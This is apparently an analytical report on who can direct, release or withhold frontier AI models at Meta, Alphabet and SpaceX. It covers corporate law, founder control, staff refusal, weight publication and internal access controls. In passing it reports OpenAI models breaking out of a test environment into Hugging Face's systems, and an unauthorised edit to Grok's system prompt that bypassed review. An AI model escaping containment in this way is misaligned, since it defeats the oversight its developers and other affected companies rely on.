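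The Delaware Supreme Court then reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026, without deciding whether the agreement had complied with section 141(a). Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains the reasoning. Moelis & Company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the contract was at most voidable, meaning it had effect until someone successfully challenged it. Ordinary time limits apply to such a challenge, and the fund had waited nearly nine years after the agreement to sue, well past the three-year limit. Shareholders can still object to a particular use of such a contract, but for any recent agreement they would have to overcome section 122(18).

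Mark and Robyn Jones, the founders of the insurance business Goosehead, and a few other early owners took the company public in 2018 with one vote per share. Under an agreement with these owners, the company needed their approval to hire, dismiss, replace or pay the chief executive and four other senior officers. The owners could also designate the nominees for most of the board seats. These rights lasted as long as the owners held at least 10% of the common stock, so the owners still had them after selling enough shares to lose their majority.

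In September 2022 Goosehead appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son as chief financial officer. The Class A stock fell by more than 21% in a day, reducing the company's market value by over $243 million, and a shareholder sued. In the settlement, which Laster approved on 30 June 2026, the early owners gave up their veto over hiring and dismissing officers but kept their veto over pay. The board may now override the remaining vetoes if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it.

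So a founder can keep influence over the chief executive's post by contract, without a majority of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin would have the most use for such a contract, because their joint majority at Alphabet is the smallest of the three. If the directors agreed, Alphabet could promise to consult the founders before appointing or dismissing a chief executive, and could give them a veto that outlasted their majority. A veto over appointments would not let them tell a chief executive what to do with a Gemini model, so the contract would also need a specific promise about the model to give them that power.

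### Founders with and without the chief executive's post

Zuckerberg needs none of these devices, because he is already chief executive and his votes protect him from the board.

Zuckerberg described one of Meta's release decisions in a post on X on 15 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had postponed the release of Muse, which it calls a model, by several months for more safety testing and security reviews. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* calls Muse an AI agent. Zuckerberg was arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. He thinks a laboratory that considers its model unsafe should delay it on its own instead of waiting for its competitors to agree. His post is self-interested and weak evidence of how Meta reached the decision or who first proposed the delay. But the delay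 happened without a shareholder vote or an agreement with anyone outside the company.

In 2026 Meta also declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark, an earlier model, citing safety, then pledged in August to open a version, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. It repeatedly delayed the model's programming interface, partly because of bugs and infrastructure, according to Open Source For You's *Muse Spark Delay Raises Questions Over Meta's AI Monetisation Plans*. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* reports that Zuckerberg has called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models without releasing them. A chief executive with a voting majority can make and reverse such release decisions, and the other shareholders have no formal say in them.

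Page and Brin don't have that position. If Pichai opposed them and all ten of Alphabet's directors voted, the founders would need four of the seven independent directors to pass a motion instructing him.

The founders may have a shorter way, through the executive committee they share with Pichai. Delaware lets a board give a committee nearly all of its power to manage the company, except for changing the bylaws and a few matters that go to a shareholder vote. By default, a majority of a committee's members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so Page and Brin could outvote Pichai two to one. If Alphabet's board has given the committee broad authority, the founders could issue an instruction to the company without persuading or replacing any independent directors. The independent directors could presumably vote to take the committee's powers away, but unless they had seen the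 instruction coming, they could do so only after it had gone out.

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is one step further from the founders, because Alphabet owns Google and Google owns the laboratory. When a laboratory is a separate legal company, its parent holds the shares, and the parent's officers decide how to vote them. The laboratory's managers therefore couldn't rely on their own board to protect them from Google, which could replace the board. Lasting legal independence would require a charter or contract that the parent had agreed to.

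### What directors and officers may refuse

Fiduciary duty leaves directors a good deal of discretion. Delaware defers to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. The law would protect a Meta director who voted against a release because they thought it would harm the company, and it would equally protect a careful director who voted with Zuckerberg. The duty therefore allows directors to resist a controlling shareholder but rarely requires them to.

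It also points them towards the company's interest, which may differ from the public's. A director worried about a model's danger to outsiders would do best to argue that it could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Zuckerberg made a similar case for caution in the September post, arguing that companies will be careful because they will face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. That is plausible for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for, but much less convincing for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

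Directors also depend on others for their facts. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the source's competence. This is sensible, since few directors can evaluate a frontier model themselves. But the officers who want to release a model may also supervise the people who write its safety report. If that report is mistaken, the section would still protect directors who reasonably believed it.

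An officer has less room to refuse than a director. Officers, "absent a contract, serve at the pleasure of the board", according to a treatise on Delaware law quoted in Noble's Westech opinion. If the founders wanted a model withheld and Pichai refused, he could force them to take the matter to the full board, where the seven independent directors might side with him. If the board sided with the founders, he could comply, resign or wait to be dismissed. The officers below Zuckerberg and Musk can't usefully appeal to their boards, because each founder can replace most or all of the directors who would hear the appeal.

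### What a lawsuit can stop

A shareholder who objects to a decision may ask a court to block it in advance with an injunction or to award damages afterwards. For a frontier model, only an injunction is likely to be of much use, because damages can't retrieve published weights. But the shareholder must learn of the plan in time to seek one, which is unlikely if the company intends to use the model only internally.

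Delaware has made these suits harder to bring against a controlling shareholder. Senate Bill 21, enacted in March 2025, rewrote section 144, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The court also upheld its application to earlier events, as WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) explains. According to Skadden (2026), directors, officers and controlling shareholders who follow the steps in the law are now protected from injunctions and damages.

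The new section defines a controlling shareholder as someone who has a majority of the votes, has the right to choose most of the directors, or has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder. Zuckerberg meets the definition. Page and Brin don't meet it separately, because each has less than a third of Alphabet's votes. They meet it together only if they have an agreement, arrangement or understanding with each other. Two founders who merely tended to vote alike might therefore not owe the duties of a controlling shareholder, although they would still owe duties as directors.

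The protected steps apply to a transaction between the company and its controlling shareholder, or any act that brings the controlling shareholder a benefit, financial or otherwise, that the other shareholders don't share. An ordinary product release wouldn't normally qualify, because any gain goes to all the shareholders through the company. Giving a controlling founder private access to an unreleased model might qualify, and so might granting a cheap licence to another business he owns.

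Such a deal is safe if it is fair to the company, or if the other shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote. It's also safe if a committee with the power to reject it approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. The committee needs only two members with no personal interest in the deal. The statute presumes that directors have no such interest if the board has found them independent, under stock exchange rules, of both the company and the controlling shareholder. A founder's votes for a director don't, on their own, count as evidence against that presumption. So two of Meta's twelve directors, both elected by Zuckerberg, could largely protect a deal with him from lawsuits.

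| Situation at a Delaware company | Injunction beforehand | Damages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A founder favours a risky release, and any gain goes to all shareholders | Unlikely if the directors acted loyally and carefully | Unlikely for the same reason |
| A controlling founder gets private use of a model, and two disinterested directors on an empowered committee approve | No, unless the approval was defective | No, unless the approval was defective |
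| The founder gets the same benefit without that approval or a vote of the other shareholders | Possible, unless the terms are fair | Possible, unless the terms are fair |
| An officer acts without an approval that the charter or bylaws require | Possible | Uncertain |

Senate Bill 21 expressly preserves the kind of claim in the last row. A shareholder can still ask a court to stop an act that violates the company's charter, its bylaws or a government order that binds the company. Rules about AI would therefore be easier to enforce in court as bylaws than as a published policy. The bill also shields a controlling shareholder from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality or an improper personal benefit. If Zuckerberg negligently pressed the directors into a disastrous release, he would owe no damages for that as a shareholder.

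At SpaceX, the 3% threshold keeps most shareholders from bringing this kind of claim. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the funds behind Levine, DiNapoli and Frost would each need about $15 billion of SpaceX stock to reach it together, and they would still face the Texas presumptions in the directors' favour.

### Whether a safety framework binds the owner

Meta, Google and xAI publish safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework may name the executive or committee that decides whether to release a model. But the company's officers or directors can amend the framework, make an exception or change the committee's members. Unless a law, charter provision, bylaw or contract backs it, a framework has roughly the force of any other internal policy.

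A company's framework therefore restrains some owners more than others. At Meta and SpaceX, the people who apply the framework work for the controlling shareholder, who is also chief executive and could overrule them. Page and Brin have no such authority over the staff who apply Google's framework. If the framework blocked a release they wanted, they would first have to persuade Pichai or the board. The framework could also help Pichai resist them, because he could point out that the release would break a published commitment.

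Outside reviewers do little to change this. Zuckerberg wrote in September that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, already has independent experts and critics review its work, and he encouraged other laboratories to do the same. Reviewers can embarrass a company that ignores them, but they can't stop a release without some legal right to do so.

Section 122(18) offers a way to create a limit that survives a change of board, although the legislature wrote it with investors like Moelis in mind. Meta could sign a contract with a pension fund that owns its stock, promising not to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities without an outside evaluator's consent. The statute allows a company to give this right of consent to any person or body. If Zuckerberg then replaced the whole board, the new directors would inherit the contract, and the fund could sue over a breach.

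Meta might break the promise and pay damages, unless a court ordered it to comply. The fund could also release Meta from the contract, perhaps in return for something else it wanted. And the directors would first have to sign the contract, knowing that Zuckerberg could remove them for it.

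## Whether employees carry out the order

When a chief executive gives an order about a model, other people have to carry it out. They may comply, stall, resign or wait to be dismissed. The power to dismiss them is of little use if the chief executive can't replace them before the order has to take effect.

How many people must comply depends on the order. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with the relevant skills. If training its next model takes 400 of them, the order fails when 601 refuse. If publishing the weights of a finished model takes five, and an officer may ask anyone, 996 would have to refuse. An officer who wants a quiet internal deployment can approach the five most willing people and tell nobody else, so most of the staff never get a chance to object. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the staff needed to build a model and to release one is probably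 about that large.

In 2023, OpenAI employees overturned a decision that the board had full legal power to make. A year earlier, however, Twitter's new owner removed the directors, the top executives and about half the staff within eight days, and the service kept running.

### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit's board governed OpenAI, and no investor could vote its directors out. On Friday 17 November four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. Brockman quit the same day, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the four directors. Fortune (2023) repeated a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed about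 how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, interim chief executive. She held the post for less than a weekend, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered Altman a job, which gave the rest of the staff a place to follow him. Other investors were still trying to bring him back to OpenAI, and Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

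On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people had signed at the outset. McKay, in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, counted more than 650 signatures by 11:45 a.m., more than 700 by 2:11 p.m. and 737 by 6:58 p.m. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

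Murati publicly backed Altman, and Sutskever signed the letter against the board he sat on. He wrote that he had never meant to harm the company. Mobile World Live reported that the staff also wanted Brockman back and asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd.

On Tuesday the three remaining directors were still refusing to resign. Late that day OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, with a new board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the three remaining directors to keep his seat. The directors had reversed their decision to remove Altman after four days, though no court or shareholder had forced them to.

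The directors could refuse to reinstate Altman and, on paper, keep the company's models, since OpenAI owned the weights regardless of who worked there. But the staff could quit, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made that threat credible. Without it, 747 people would have had to find new jobs separately. The 23 employees who hadn't signed the letter might have kept a finished model online, if they had the right passwords, but they couldn't have built the next one. Investors would also have had little reason to put more money into a company without researchers.

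The staff never had to carry out the threat, so nobody knows how many of the 747 signers would have left. Signing became safer with each new name, and by Monday evening an employee may have felt more exposed by staying off the list than by joining it.

### Twitter, 27 October to 4 November 2022

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The merger made him the sole director, according to a regulatory filing described in City AM's *Musk becomes sole Twitter director after dissolving board* (2022). The Block's *Elon Musk takes sole control of Twitter* (2022) lists the nine directors who lost their seats. Musk promptly dismissed three top executives, including Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, and Ned Segal, the head of finance.

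Over the following weekend he cut a few employees at director and vice-president level. Other managers had to list the people on their teams Twitter could do without, and product managers had a target of half. Engineers and senior staff from Tesla, Musk's car company, reviewed the lists, which ranked people partly by how much they had contributed to Twitter's code. Fortune (2022) attributes these details to people familiar with the matter.

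On Thursday 3 November, Twitter told all employees by email that they would learn the next day whether they still had jobs. *Here's the memo that Elon Musk's Twitter sent out* (Wagner and Ludlow, 2022) describes the layoffs as a way to reduce costs. About half of the 7,500 staff lost their jobs on Friday, as the company's head of safety publicly confirmed. At least one lawsuit accused Twitter of breaking federal law by failing to give notice, according to *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs as critics see a 'lack of care'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022). Such a claim can win compensation without restoring the workforce.

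Twitter, which Musk later renamed X, is still running. Zuckerberg used it in September 2026 to post about delaying Muse. X's survival shows that Musk could do without a great many people, but it doesn't show how well the service worked in the meantime.

Twitter is a poor test of what happens when staff refuse. Musk decided who left, and employees who had lost their jobs could no longer refuse to work. Twitter's old board had also agreed to sell the company, so there were no rival directors for the staff to rally behind. Twitter's employees each learned by email whether they still had a job, whereas OpenAI's employees could watch the number of signatures on their letter rise by the hour.

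The work also differed, because Twitter had a finished product to keep online, while OpenAI's value lay largely in models it had yet to build. A company with a frontier model today needs both kinds of work. An owner who lost half the staff might still be able to serve the current model, much as Musk kept Twitter online, but have no chance of training the next one on time.

### A threshold model of refusal

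An employee's decision to refuse depends a good deal on what colleagues do, because an employer can dismiss ten people more easily than a thousand. In a well-known 1978 account of this kind of behaviour, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does.

A simple version for a company works like this. An employee who refuses an order loses the job unless the employer gives way. Let *L* be the employee's financial loss in that case: the pay and unvested stock (shares that employees receive only if they stay) that the employee forfeits, minus whatever an outside job offer makes up. Let *c* be the loss that the employee would accept in order not to take part. Let *q* be the fraction of the staff who refuse, and let *k* measure how hard they are to replace. The chance that the employer gives way is then *kq*,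 up to a maximum of 1. The employee refuses if

*c* ≥ (1 − *kq*) × *L*

which puts the employee's threshold at *q* = (1 − *c*/*L*) / *k*.

Suppose 1,000 employees would each forfeit $1.2 million but have outside offers that make up $300,000 of it, so *L* is $900,000. Suppose also that *k* is 2, so the employer is certain to give way once half the staff refuse. The employees' dislike of the order, *c*, is spread evenly from zero to $1 million. An employee with a *c* of $300,000 would refuse too once a third of the staff had refused.

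At first only the 100 people with a *c* of at least $900,000 refuse. Their refusal has a 20% chance of success, which lowers everyone's expected loss to $720,000, so 280 people are now willing to refuse. With 280 refusing, the chance of success rises to 56% and the expected loss falls to $396,000, which raises the total to 604. That is more than half, so the employer gives way, and the remaining 396 can join at no risk.

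Small changes to these conditions can produce a very different result:

| Change | Refuse at first | Refuse in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outside offers make up only $100,000 of the loss | 0 | 0 |
| The same weak offers, but staff dislike the order twice as much | 450 | 1,000 |
| Staff are easier to replace (*k* = 0.5) | 100 | About 180 |
| Staff hear of only a quarter of the refusals | 100 | About 180 |
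| The employer dismisses the first 100 before anyone joins them | 100 | 100 |

Lowering the outside offer by $200,000 changes the outcome from everyone refusing to nobody refusing. A $200,000 retention bonus, paid only to people who stay, would have the same effect. The employer can also win by hiding the refusals or acting quickly. Once the first 100 have gone, nobody left has a *c* as high as $900,000, so nobody is willing to go next.

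The model makes the tipping point sharper than it would be in a real company. It assumes that dislike of the order is spread evenly across the staff and that people can estimate the chance of success, and it leaves out friendship, anger and fear. But it explains why the same staff might obey one month and revolt the next without much change in their opinions.

Microsoft's offer brought *L* close to zero at OpenAI. *L* may even have been negative, since many employees had a financial stake in the company that would have lost much of its value if their colleagues had left. When *L* is zero or less, everyone who dislikes the order refuses, whatever the others do. The 500 or so early signatures are consistent with this, but also with a cascade that had already finished in private conversations over the weekend. The public counts aren't enough to tell which happened.

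Musk had decided that he could run Twitter with half its staff. Refusal by the other half would have done him little harm, so *k* was very low until most of the people he wanted to keep refused as well. A frontier AI company that wanted to train a new model would be in a weaker position than Twitter, unless AI agents could do much of its specialists' work.

### Whether staff would resist a founder

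OpenAI's employees showed that staff can defeat a board when they revolted in defence of their chief executive. Their revolt is much weaker evidence that staff would defy a founder who gave them an order they disliked, because most of the conditions that helped the OpenAI employees would be missing.

OpenAI's employees had a leader, whom they wanted back, and they could all go to Microsoft, which could plausibly take in the whole company because it already ran the data centres OpenAI used. Their financial interests also matched their loyalty. Employees who refused to train a model for Zuckerberg or Musk would have to find a leader among themselves, and would be risking their stock to stop something that might well make it more valuable. A rival might hire the best-known researchers within days, but companies rarely make offers to several hundred people at once.

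If a board fight like OpenAI's happened at Meta or SpaceX, the staff's loyalty might help the founder. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg over a model he wanted to release, and most of the AI division threatened to leave with him, the directors might have to reinstate him before he used any of his shareholder votes. Musk would gain less from a staff revolt at SpaceX because he can already veto his own dismissal.

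Alphabet is the closest match to OpenAI, because its founders don't hold the chief executive's post. If Larry Page and Sergey Brin had Sundar Pichai dismissed for refusing to release a Gemini model, Google's researchers could threaten to leave with him. Like OpenAI's board, the founders would then have a clear legal right to act but too few people to carry out their orders. But they are better known to the staff than OpenAI's outside directors were, so some employees might side with them.

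Even after a successful walkout, the founder still has the weights. Staff who leave can slow development of the next model, but they can't take the current one with them or make the company stop using it.

Employees may also think refusing is futile. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that they may need to slow down, although any company that did so alone would lose ground to the others. An engineer may similarly reason that if one company's staff won't build a dangerous system, another's will. This reasoning lowers *c* in the model, since people will give up less for a refusal they expect to make no difference.

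### What staff protests have changed

The best-known case of Google employees changing a company decision involved Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to help with it. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai, Google's chief executive, to withdraw, and a few people resigned. In June Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, which ran into 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

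Page was chief executive of Alphabet at the time, and he and Brin held a majority of the votes, so employees changed a decision at a company that its founders controlled. But the contract was small, and the founders lost little by giving it up. The signatories were also a small fraction of Google's workforce, well below the half that makes an employer give way in the example above. The value of *k* therefore depends on how much the employer wants what it has ordered, as well as on the cost of replacing staff. Google might have held out much longer over Gemini than it did over Maven.

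The pledge about weapons that employees won in 2018 didn't last either. Google removed it from its principles in February 2025, so an employee who had stayed because of it would have had to start the protest again.

A year later, the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for purposes that Anthropic had ruled out. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. By then, according to TechRadar, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating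 to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

A somewhat larger letter followed on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They point out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later.

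Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Several of their bosses signed too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter was therefore a request to a government, made with the support of some of the employers, and is little evidence of who would refuse an order.

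In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list by akrolsmir (2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 worked for other employers, so very few or none came from xAI and SpaceX. Musk's staff may be less worried, or more reluctant to sign. Either would make a refusal less likely at the company where the other checks on the owner are weakest.

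Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous. Colleagues who see an anonymous signature learn that somebody agrees with them, but not whom they could count on. John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Jeff Klingner of Google, who both signed by name, gave spreading common knowledge as a reason for the letter. Klingner wrote that people at the various laboratories in China and the US can coordinate once they all see that the others also want to slow down. In the threshold model, refusals stay at about 180 when staff hear of only a quarter of them, but all the staff would refuse if they had full information. A public list of names is one way to give staff more of that information.

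Eleven weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

Three of the people at OpenAI who had signed by name, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, soon lost their jobs. The company confirmed on 9 October that it had parted ways with them the week before. Its security team had questioned them in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones because it suspected that they had leaked information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear.

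OpenAI's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), says that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak says his managers told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Wang called on the remaining employees to take a stand.

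Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in public, but it hasn't said how. In the threshold model, firing a few outspoken people early can stop a refusal from spreading, whatever the reason for firing them, because it removes the people with the highest *c*. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's remaining staff made no comment. In 2023, 747 employees had signed a letter supporting Altman within a day.

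In late November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. On 30 November Amodei confirmed part of this, saying that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Staff pressure may have contributed, but Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, so he and his employees may simply have wanted the same thing.

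### Legal protection for refusing and reporting

Most employees in the United States work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whether the law protects someone who refuses an order therefore depends mainly on whether the order is illegal. California's labour code bars employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break a law or regulation. Texas, SpaceX's home state, protects much less. Under the state supreme court's 1985 ruling in *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck*, an employee can sue if refusing to commit a crime was the only reason for the dismissal. An xAI engineer who works in California would normally have California's protection.

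Many of the orders that might worry an engineer would be legal. A release that breached the company's own safety framework would usually break only an internal policy. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so an order that breached it would be legal too. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, called the accord "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

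New laws would widen the protection even if they didn't mention employees. Amodei wants Congress to stop companies from using a new model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days. If Congress agreed, an order to start sooner would be illegal, and California's labour code would protect an engineer there who refused it. State laws could have the same effect. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), written by lawmakers who have already sponsored such laws, calls the recent misbehaviour of AI agents a warning shot.

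The law also protects people who report wrongdoing, but the protection depends on whom they tell. California's code covers an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with the authority to investigate it. METR is a private organisation, so a researcher who passes information to it has to rely largely on the employer's permission. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about what the researchers had permission to share and how.

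A lawsuit comes too late to stop the order. On the day OpenAI dismissed Korbak, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and by the time a court ruled on such a case, the model would probably be out of date. Legal protection can still affect what employees do beforehand, because it lowers the loss they expect from refusing. In the worked example, nobody refused when *L* was $1.1 million. If a law gave each employee a one-in-five chance of recovering the whole amount, the expected loss would fall to $880,000. 120 people would then refuse at the start, and eventually the rest would too.

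*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting objectors inside the company before anyone needs a lawyer. Every important decision about a model would have a record of who challenged it and who overruled the challenge. An outside supervisor would keep the challengers' names from the public so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. The paper compares this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished.

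Toyota's managers want the cord that lets workers stop the assembly line to work, because it catches faults that would cost the company money later. A founder who had ordered a release over his engineers' objections would have less reason to want a similar mechanism, and he could abolish it like any other internal policy.

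## Who can run, stop, release or withhold a model

Employees who agree to carry out an order still need computers, a copy of the weights and accounts that let them use both. Other people may control some of these. For example, a landlord may own the data centre, and a security engineer may hold a key to the stored weights.

### What a model runs on

A trained model is a set of files that does nothing until somebody loads it onto specialised chips. The files are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The chips are much harder to move or replace because they fill whole buildings and use as much electricity as a city.

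SpaceX's COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II data centres together provided about 1.0 gigawatt in spring 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX told investors that it had the first COLOSSUS cluster running in 122 days, inside a former factory, and the first COLOSSUS II cluster in 91 days. It generated almost all of the power on site and relies heavily on gas turbines. A shortage of gas or cooling water could therefore hold back work on Grok even if everyone at the company agreed on what to do.

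People access the machines through accounts with different permissions, such as permission to start training jobs, read the weights or edit the model's standing instructions. Administrators assign these permissions, and a few of them can usually grant any permission to anyone, including themselves.

Users reach the model through a service, the software that receives each request, adds the standing instructions, passes both to a copy of the model and filters the answer. An engineer who controls this service can replace one model with another, or shut off access, without changing the weights.

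### Permission and access for each decision

Few companies publish detailed internal rules for these decisions. The table outlines a typical arrangement at a company that owns its machines and keeps its weights private.

| Decision | Whose permission it normally needs | Who has the access to do it | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Chief executive or head of AI, who divide up the chips | Training team and the operators of the cluster | Yes, by stopping it, but the chip time is lost |
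| Stop a run | Head of the project, or the engineer on duty if something breaks | Anyone who can cancel jobs or cut the power | Yes, from the last saved copy |
| Deploy a model inside the company | Head of AI | A few engineers who can load the weights | Partly, because the code and research it produced remain |
| Deploy it to the public through an app | Chief executive or a release committee | Team that runs the service | Partly, because users keep the answers |
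| Alter its standing instructions | Owner of the product, plus a reviewer | One engineer, unless the system enforces the review | Yes, often within minutes |
| Withdraw it | Chief executive or head of the product | Team that runs the service | Yes, while the company keeps the weights |
| Publish the weights | Chief executive, usually after legal and safety reviews | Anyone who can copy the weights out of the company | No |

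Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can give themselves any of the permissions in the second column, so at Meta and SpaceX only a lack of the access in the third column could hold them back. Larry Page and Sergey Brin would need other people's permission and access, unless Alphabet's board has delegated the decision to the committee they sit on.

Stopping a run can be expensive. robonomics (2026) calculates in *SpaceX* that Google is paying SpaceX about $11.50 an hour for each chip it rents. At that price, stopping a run on 100,000 chips for a day wastes about $28 million, unless the company has other work for them. An engineer who is allowed to stop a run may well hesitate to do so over a vague worry.

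### Publishing weights

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and that Meta distilled it from Muse, training the small model to imitate the larger one. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta designed it to run on a laptop. Compressed to about four bits per parameter, the model takes up some 15 gigabytes and takes twenty minutes to download over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second.

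Other people soon posted their own copies online. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers compressed versions, with instructions for running them on a private computer. *Optime 30B* (arpecious, 2026) is a model posted under a different name with Meta's description of Muse Glimmer attached, so someone searching for copies by name might miss it.

The law wouldn't help Meta get the model back, because Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Willison (2026) prefers this licence to those of Meta's older Llama models, which restricted some uses. A stricter licence would have let Meta sue people who misused the weights, but only after finding them. If Zuckerberg changed his mind, Meta could do little more than delete its own page and stop improving the model.

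Muse Glimmer is far smaller than a frontier model, so Meta gave up little by publishing it. Meta has also pledged to open a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Fewer people have the machines to run it, but a government or a large company would.

A company can publish withheld weights a month later, but it can't undo publishing them too early. Delay by a reluctant engineer or director is therefore more valuable for the decision to publish weights than for any other decision in the table.

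### The Grok prompt changes

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI then announced that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt (its standing instructions) without authorisation so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. In its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints, xAI admitted that the person had bypassed its process for reviewing prompt changes.

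It was the second such case in three months. In February, xAI also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without a review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI didn't specify the new checks. The company also didn't explain how the person had obtained such extensive access.

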